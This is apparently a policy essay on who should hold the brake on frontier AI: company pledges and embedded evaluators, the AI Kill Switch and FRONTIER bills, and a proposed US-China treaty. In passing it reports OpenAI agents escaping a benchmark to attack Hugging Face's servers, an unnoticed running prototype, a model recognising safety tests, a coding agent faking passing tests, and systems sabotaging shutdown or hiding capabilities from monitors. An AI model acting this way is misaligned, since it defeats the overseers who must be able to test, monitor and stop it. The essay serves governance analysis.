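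This answers part of the objection. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights that admission. An embedded evaluator could find what the company left out. Amodei reported that by November such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. They could presumably confirm whether Anthropic delayed pretraining until January.

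The evaluators could not make the developer wait, however. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison shows what the evaluators lack. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor over a disagreement. The supervisor can also move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who can only look and publish is closer to an auditor.

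The paper proposes paying evaluators from a fund to which all the companies contribute, and giving them power over a short published list of actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox. A contract could create this power without a new law, though the paper argues that it would need a law to last. It also argues that having the power is not enough. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

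### Checkpoints and a joint pause

Companies that would lose too much by stopping alone might agree to stop together. According to Perez, Amodei's proposal includes coordinated capability checkpoints. In a checkpoint system, a company can keep building until a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software that billions of people use. The company then has to show that it can control the model before making it more powerful. It loses little time if it has good evidence, but has to wait if it still has a problem to solve.

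80,000 Hours likes the logic but doubts the tests, because Astra could often recognise them. A checkpoint also takes effect only once a dangerous model exists, and by then someone could steal it. Each company sets its own thresholds and grades its own models, so an agreement would need an outsider to do both.

Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California had asked for something similar nine days before Amodei's essay. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The legislators don't regard it as a substitute for legislation, but they want the companies to begin because AI is likely to advance faster than governments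 can act. The statement is only one page long, so it understandably doesn't specify a pace, a trigger or a penalty, but this leaves the companies with nearly all the hard choices.

A joint pause might also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as price fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Suppose three companies agree that if any of them finds a dangerous capability, all three will stop developing that type of model until they have adequate safeguards. An engineer would see this as a safety measure, but a court could see it as an agreement among competitors to produce less, which is a classic example of what the Act was written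 to prevent.

A violation requires an agreement between companies, so a company that decides on its own to pause is probably safe. This may be one attraction of conditional promises like Anthropic's, which each company can make separately. But companies would need to exchange a good deal of information to know whether the conditions held, and that exchange would raise the same legal concern. Even if a court would eventually approve a joint pause, cautious lawyers may not allow it because of the risk of a lawsuit.

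Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which treats joint research more leniently but excludes agreements to restrict output. The amendment would allow restrictions tied to a specific danger if they were transparent, temporary and open to review. Felstead also suggests that companies could ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before acting on it. Amodei wants the government to grant an antitrust exemption.

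Felstead's narrow version seems better than a general exemption. A pause that the leading companies design for themselves could also protect their position against smaller competitors, but a time limit with outside review would make that harder.

### Applying a test to Anthropic

Rosenbacke and colleagues, who include the public health researcher Martin McKee, want every developer to answer in public who inside the company can say no, who outside it can, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. To keep the replies from being mere statements of support, they require each one to contain four things:

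- a named person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest admission that it has done neither.

Anthropic is a fair company to test this on because it has published so much. On who inside the company can say no, its policy gives a date, July 8, 2026, but identifies the decision-makers only as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Amodei is well known as the chief executive and put his own name to the November delay, but a job title is not enough under the paper's rule.

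The policy contains many numbers, including the 200 or more employees who must receive the unredacted Risk Report, but none is a count of decisions that someone challenged, changed or stopped. The paper gives the most weight to decisions changed after a challenge, because a high number of stops could mean either vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on.

Anthropic does better on whether it has ever used a stop. The June shutdown is good public evidence that it can take a model offline quickly, but the government made that decision. Anthropic's own decisions to hold back Mythos and delay pretraining are better evidence that it is willing to stop, but outsiders have had much less chance to observe them.

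Anthropic's policy is weaker on who outside the company can stop it. The policy provides for outside reviewers, who must be approved by the trust and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic must commission a full review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk, or when the trust asks for one. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and cannot delay anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside it could stop anything.

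Anthropic could fix much of this without slowing down. It could name the officer, publish the number of challenged decisions, and ask its embedded evaluators to confirm the date pretraining starts. Giving them the right to postpone that date would be a much larger concession, because it would bind Anthropic while its competitors could continue.

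## A government holds the brake

The main reason to want a government to hold the brake is that a law could bind Anthropic and its competitors on the same day. If Anthropic let outside evaluators postpone its training runs, it would bind itself while its competitors carried on.

### The case for a public authority

In the kind of close race that Anthropic's promises don't cover, a government could order a careless company to stop, or order every leading company to stop at once. Companies that obeyed would also face much less antitrust risk, because they would not be making an agreement with one another.

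A government can also act when stopping is bad for business, because officials don't lose customers to Google when Anthropic's models go offline. They can subpoena evidence that a company would rather keep, and they answer to voters, at least indirectly. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers of powerful AI to keep a guaranteed ability to shut it down. Voters who want that ability may still disagree about who should decide when to use it.

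Perhaps the most persuasive argument is that the government will stop models whether or not Congress writes a law for it. In June the Commerce Department did so with export rules that were not designed for chatbots, and officials got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 without a legal order. A statute could specify which official decides, what evidence that official needs and how the company can appeal. People who distrust the administration have at least as much reason to want those limits as people who trust it.

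### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face told the public about the attack. That date is evidence against the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident.

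A company falls under the bill only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, or it operates a product that contains one.
- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

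The bill covers only laboratories that meet both the $100 million and the $500 million tests, so a new laboratory that had spent $1 billion on training and sold nothing would be outside it. Some press accounts treat the tests as alternatives, which makes the bill look much broader than it is. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives them correctly.

The revenue test may be too narrow for the sponsors' purposes. It counts money earned from "such technology" in the previous year, which could mean either a particular model or all of a company's large models together. On the first reading, Anthropic could not have met the test for Fable 5 in June, when the model had been on sale for three days, though it would easily have met the test on the second.

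The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could clear this up. It would have 90 days to update the definitions of the covered companies and technology, and would then revisit them every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the July 13 text does not give it the power to redefine incidents.

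### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA would make rules requiring each covered company to have four capacities:

- to stop inference, so that the model produces no more output;
- to end users' access;
- to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as a risk;
- to shut the technology down.

Finer control over users would have helped Anthropic in June. The bill doesn't require nationality checks, but a company used to suspending selected groups of users might have found a narrower way to comply.

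CISA must also consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, but it can leave them out of its rules. It must consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. None of the four required capacities clearly applies to a training run.

This half of the bill is close to the legal requirement Jack Clark suggested in September. If he is right that most laboratories can already shut their systems down, they would have to do little to comply, and the requirement's value would depend on whether CISA made them prove the switch worked. In July, OpenAI missed a running copy of its own prototype, which is a reason to ask for proof.

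### When Homeland Security could order a stop

The other half of the bill creates a stop authority. A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown. Any of these events counts, provided it happens outside structured testing:

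- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

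The definition of lost control is very wide. It arguably covers a coding agent that fakes a passing test instead of fixing the bug, because the agent is pursuing a goal nobody intended. Few people would want Homeland Security to shut down a model over that. The main protection against such a shutdown is the proportionality requirement, which a court would have to interpret with little guidance.

The trigger is narrow in one respect, because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred" before acting. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, describes a power to act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. But the bill mentions credible risk only when describing the measures that companies should be ready to take. If a developer discovered that a model already on sale could guide a novice through making a pathogen,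 the Secretary could not order anything until one of the listed events took place.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and allows the model to be run again later. Homeland Security must then verify the stop through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. This check is one of the best parts of the bill, because without it the public would have to rely on the company's word that the model had stopped.

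The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The order has no time limit, and the bill does not require the Secretary to specify what the company must fix before it can restart the model. A company might repair the fault within a week and then wait months for the Secretary to lift the order or a judge to rule. The four House members who wrote to Commerce in June asked what would persuade the department to lift its order, and the next company stopped under this bill would have the same question.

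The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with just enough revenue to be covered by the bill takes about 15 days to bring in $20 million, while a company with sales of $50 billion a year takes under four hours. The fine probably matters less to the largest developers than the Secretary's power to refer a case to the Attorney General, who can seek a court order.

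### An escaped test, an internal model and an open one

The bill may not cover either of the summer's incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and the suspension of the two Anthropic models, although Lieu's office wrote that it addresses the problems behind both.

The Anthropic case is the simpler of the two. Amazon's researchers were looking for a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which sounds like structured testing. No public account suggests that the model hid anything, resisted a shutdown or did serious damage.

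OpenAI's agents began their attack during a benchmark run, so the bill's testing exclusion might apply. Government lawyers could reasonably argue that it doesn't, because the bill defines red-teaming, a search for a system's flaws by attacking it, as something that happens in a controlled environment, and agents on another company's production servers have left one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The better reading is probably that the exclusion ends at the test's boundaries, because excusing every escape from a test environment would defeat the purpose of the bill. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

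Even a clearer bill would not have helped Hugging Face much. During the attack, neither company knew whose agents were responsible, so Homeland Security would not have known which company to order. The incident seems to support the view of Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to solve an intrusion immediately.

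Another difficulty is that OpenAI never offered customers the prototype that did most of the attacking. The bill covers companies that make the technology available to a third party, so it appears to exclude a model that only its developer's staff can use. This gap is serious because a developer's most capable model may be used internally for months before anyone can buy it. CISA might narrow the gap by updating its definitions, though a court could object if the agency dropped a condition that Congress wrote.

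The bill is even harder to apply to open-weight models. A company that published weights and also sold a hosted version could come under the bill if it earned enough, and it could switch off its own servers. If "shut down such technology" includes downloaded copies, no company could obey, and the bill would in effect forbid covered companies from publishing the weights of their largest models. If it means only the company's own copies, the model would stay in use after a shutdown order. The bill tells CISA to consider how a company makes its weights available but lets the agency choose between these readings. Lieu seems more worried about closed models. In an August interview, he gave their unauthorised hacks as the reason to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

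### California's earlier attempt

California legislators had dealt with some of these problems two years earlier in S.B. 1047. The bill required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a model that would use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. A full shutdown included stopping training, so it could apply to a model that was not yet on sale. It covered only copies under the developer's control, so developers did not have to do the impossible, but downloaded copies could keep running.

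The bill would also have required each developer to describe in advance the conditions under which it would shut a model down. Written conditions like these could have helped OpenAI's on-call staff on June 27. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off a customer's training or use of a model. But S.B. 1047 gave no official emergency power to order a stop. The state's attorney general would have had to sue and ask a judge for an injunction.

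Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the Kill Switch Act, whose revenue test would exclude even some very large models.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

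A second federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has more careful rules for starting and ending a stop. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers apply to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of revenue.

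The Secretary of Commerce could act on an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the model's developer or user. The possible harm has to be larger than in Lieu's bill, but the Secretary could act before it happens.

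| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Ground for the order | An incident that has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Model used only by its developer | Probably outside the bill | Within the bill |
| Length of the order | No limit | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
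| Conditions for restarting | None | The order must state them |
| Highest fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the risk, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order requires a written finding with reasons, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its stated conditions or the imminent risk has passed. Wilful disobedience can bring up to 10 years in prison.

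The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. This would give outside evaluators a way to get a model stopped, which the evaluators now working inside Anthropic lack.

The FRONTIER Act's weak point is judicial review. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the Act was unconstitutional. The order that took Fable 5 offline lasted 18 days, and under the Act an order of that length could begin and end without any judge considering whether it was justified. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, which limits abuse, but a few weeks offline can cost a company a lot. A hearing before a judge within the first week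 would be a simple improvement.

The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to the June order, but it might not have prevented that order. Commerce based it on the danger of foreign military intelligence obtaining the models' abilities. Officials could cite the same danger again and argue that the bill's limits did not apply.

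Open-weight models would also fall partly outside this bill. An emergency order would cover modified versions of a model and, normally, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. Someone running a downloaded copy independently would probably be free to continue.

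### What the company heads propose

In June, before either bill existed, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, so they would not be trivial for the largest companies.

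OpenAI published a weaker proposal the same month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the proposal's main requirement is an evaluation before release by Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. A stronger law that let the centre block releases would have the same limit, because an agency that cannot understand a model will either approve everything or guess.

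By the middle of the summer, the heads of the three leading American companies had each proposed a body to oversee frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares them to existing institutions:

- Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. A federal agency could block a model's release.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which the American securities industry pays for and the government oversees. Reviews before release would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling a model.
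- Altman has in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. A forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, and would use access to models and markets to make them comply.

Axios describes Amodei's agency as having its blocking power from the first day, while Anthropic's summary allows policymakers to begin with a lighter approach. Clark called Hassabis's plan "excellent", so the companies may disagree less than the comparison suggests. Still, only Amodei's version clearly gives a public official the final decision. An industry-funded body would have expertise and money sooner, but would find it harder to order an expensive stop against its largest contributors.

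All of these plans focus on release, but Amodei has since turned to an earlier stage. At the end of November he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier. His outline would let the government block risky training. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

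The most original part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he would have Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

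A compulsory wait would apply by default, whereas the orders in both House bills require an official to act. The agency would need a reason only to extend the wait. The wait would also cover a model still inside its developer, which the Kill Switch Act probably would not. But every frontier model would have to wait, including safe ones. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, but in such a close race, a developer would find it hard to accept a delay around five times as long unless its rivals did too. Amodei puts the leading Chinese models only 6 to 12 months behind, so repeated waits could also reduce the American lead.

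### Regulatory capture and false security

Axios reported in December that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process. Axios notes that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

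Most of the rules would apply only to very large developers. The Kill Switch Act exempts companies with less than $500 million in relevant revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits of developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue. Independent verification starts at $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. A small company that trained one model above 10²⁶ operations would mainly have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, though it could also receive an emergency order.

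Emergency stops would also be an odd way for incumbents to protect themselves from competitors, since incumbents are the most likely to be ordered to stop. Amodei's waiting period could even help the companies that are behind. Anthropic's voluntary version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leader and lets others catch up, but Congress might not write the same limit into law.

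The charge is stronger against certification. If the leading companies pay for the body that sets the tests, as Hassabis suggests, they will have many chances to choose tests that suit them. Sacks's criticism is a much better reason to keep the standards under public control than to have no government brake at all.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, also complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control the switch. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, whose June proposal included safeguards against misuse of the blocking power. But it's a fair criticism of the Kill Switch Act, which gives one cabinet secretary a power with no expiry date and lets the same secretary hear the first appeal.

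Thierer expects a legal minimum to become "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet and then stop trying to exceed. Regulation can have this effect, but he assumes that companies would otherwise compete to be safer, and the record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted embedded evaluators in September without any law requiring it, but in February competition had led Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause, and a legal minimum would have been useful then.

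### Bills in committee and a voluntary accord

Neither bill is law. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass it before the session ends on January 3. His position improved on November 18, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair. If the bill doesn't pass by the end of the session, he will have to reintroduce it.

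The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The main dispute is over state laws. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers. On November 19 Trahan published a revised summary under which stricter state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text ten days later. Lieu also opposes federal standards that states cannot exceed, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws.

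Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These majorities make a stop law more likely, but they are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

Until then, the main federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

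The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so they give no official the legal power to order a stop. The December deadlines concern teams and auditors, who cannot halt a model against the company's wishes. If an auditor found a dangerous model in January and the company refused to withdraw it, the government would still have to rely on something like the export letter it sent in June.

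## Rival states hold the brake together

Both House bills would bind American developers but not a laboratory in Beijing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A government that expects to lose its lead by stopping will hesitate, even if its own officials think a model is dangerous.

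A national brake also affects people outside the country that holds it. When the Commerce Department issued its order in June, users in Toronto and Berlin lost Fable 5 for 18 days, and the Canadian and German governments had no legal say in the decision. A future administration could use the same power to win a trade dispute, so a foreign bank that builds its work around an American model is relying on no president doing that.

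If rival states held the brake together, they would all stop at the same time, so none would fall behind the others by stopping. No single government could use the brake for its own ends, either.

### What the AI employees asked for

On July 28, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

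They didn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they didn't propose a speed limit or a trigger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the drafting was clever because people who consider a slowdown premature could still sign a request to prepare for one.

The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). It had 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 in early August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

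The signatories did not say who should hold the brake once it exists. "Support" could mean that Washington pays for research, negotiates a treaty or runs the whole system. The signatories' personal comments differ. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to start designing mechanisms before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, sees a US-supported effort as vital to the liberties of the free world, which may be hard to reconcile with a Chinese veto. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably attracted signatures, but it postponed the hardest negotiation, over who holds the brake.

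### A treaty with two governments on its council

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. They think learning this could take decades, and they have drafted a full treaty to block development until then.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Several models already public in 2025 had been trained with more than the treaty would allow. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would need none. The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient, since developers could otherwise build equally capable models with fewer operations. People could keep using the models they already had.

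An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, and both would have to agree to any new measure. Because the ban is the default, a veto would mostly keep it in place, and neither country could raise the limit alone. A medium-sized run would also need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese.

Elsewhere in the treaty, a veto could release the brake. A technical body could order a pause when monitoring revealed worrying abilities, but either council member could veto its decisions. Read literally, this rule would let the United States cancel a pause on an American training run. Both members must also agree before inspectors visit a suspected secret site, so a cheating country could keep them out. Denying each country a veto in its own case would fix this. The change would take only a sentence or two, but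 it might make the treaty much harder to sign.

The draft would let members use force if the council is blocked. Any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could, on its own, take "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions. The council would review the action afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a penalty against itself.

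Countries that stayed out would lose access to the chips and chip-making equipment that could be used to build superintelligence, and would be exposed to the same Protective Actions. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and broadly agree that their methods work. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the next models. Washington and Beijing would both have to agree that these conditions had been met, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely.

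Scher and colleagues also mention two mechanisms that would discourage countries from leaving. Each is a different kind of shared brake, and the table compares them with the main draft.

| | Main draft | Mutual kill switches in chips | Chip licences needing several countries' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cause a halt | The treaty bans large runs; American or Chinese inspectors can refuse medium ones | Either country, over the other's chips | Any country whose approval the chip needs |
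| Can a member veto a halt? | It can't lift the ban alone, but it can veto a pause ordered by the technical body | No | No |
| Non-members | No access to chips that could be used to build superintelligence; sanctions, then force | Untouched, unless their chips contain the switch | Untouched, if their chips lack the lock |
| How the halt ends | Both countries agree to change the limits | It doesn't, because the shutdown is permanent | The missing approval is restored |

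Kill switches stop AI fastest, but mistakes with them do the most damage. A false alarm in Beijing could permanently disable American data centres, and the Americans might expect this and strike first. Licences are less harmful because a country can renew its approval after an error.

An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties in calling for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. Such a cap has a major advantage over an emergency brake because countries agree on the rule in advance and don't have to persuade a rival to stop during a crisis.

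A cap on training is less useful once dangerous models exist. Scher and colleagues admit that if a model could already cause a catastrophe, controls would have to cover inference as well as training and would be more invasive. They wrote in November 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, and a treaty signed today would probably need those more invasive controls.

### Countries that depend on someone else's switch

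If France joined the treaty, a laboratory in Paris that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need signatures from both the United States and China, so two foreign governments could block it instead of one. France would have no matching power over a laboratory in California or Shanghai. It could recommend changes to the treaty, and the council might invite it to some discussions, but the United States and China could amend the text without its consent.

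Middle powers, countries with some wealth and influence but no frontier AI lab, have a good claim to more than this. Any catastrophe would harm them too, and as June showed, so does a stop. A European company could lose a tool on a Friday night because of a dispute between Washington and a San Francisco firm, and the Commerce Department owed it no warning, explanation or appeal.

Some of these countries also have leverage. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers need, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. Scher and colleagues leave room on the council for states with "specific leverage over AI development". But this leverage works slowly. If the Netherlands refused to ship a machine, it would reduce the future supply of chips but could not immediately stop a model.

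Each additional veto given to a middle power would make a halt harder to lift and, under the draft's present rules, a pause easier to cancel. A smaller concession would be to promise notice before a stop when time allows, and continued service for hospitals and other essential users. This would deal with much of what went wrong in June without requiring a seat on the council.

The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and national governments. A farmer in Kenya might be more likely to be heard there than on a council of two superpowers. But the assembly would have no chips or inspectors of its own, so it would still need the US and China to carry out its decisions.

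### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government has publicly proposed anything close to a joint halt. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, but neither side explicitly mentioned technology competition in its summary of the talks, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

By September AI was near the top of the agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 21 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" with China. Three days later, just before Xi arrived at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi publicly called for AI development that is "always under human control". The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) quotes all three.

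Xi sounds more willing of the two, but he has been no more specific. In the official Chinese account in Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he asked the two countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other" and to work together to prevent misuse. He did not propose a cap on training or a pause. His complaint about guarding is probably aimed at American limits on chip sales, which Beijing wants lifted in any case.

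The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describe both measures in nearly the same words. Trump then told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the United States was ahead by a year or more and that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

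Bessent had slightly larger hopes for November, saying in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement concerns how armies use AI and would not slow AI development in laboratories. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*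 (2026) fairly summarizes the two men's positions that day.

The incident channel could still be useful. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry in July instead of Hugging Face, a quick message from Washington might have kept an accident from looking like an attack. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned before the summit that a hotline's value would depend on who staffs it and how seriously each government takes it.

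Scher and colleagues would also start modestly, with joint declarations and secure channels, then add advance notice of large training runs, and only after that set actual limits. The two governments have taken a few of the early steps. Advance notice would be a better sign of progress than another declaration, because each side would have to reveal something it would rather keep secret.

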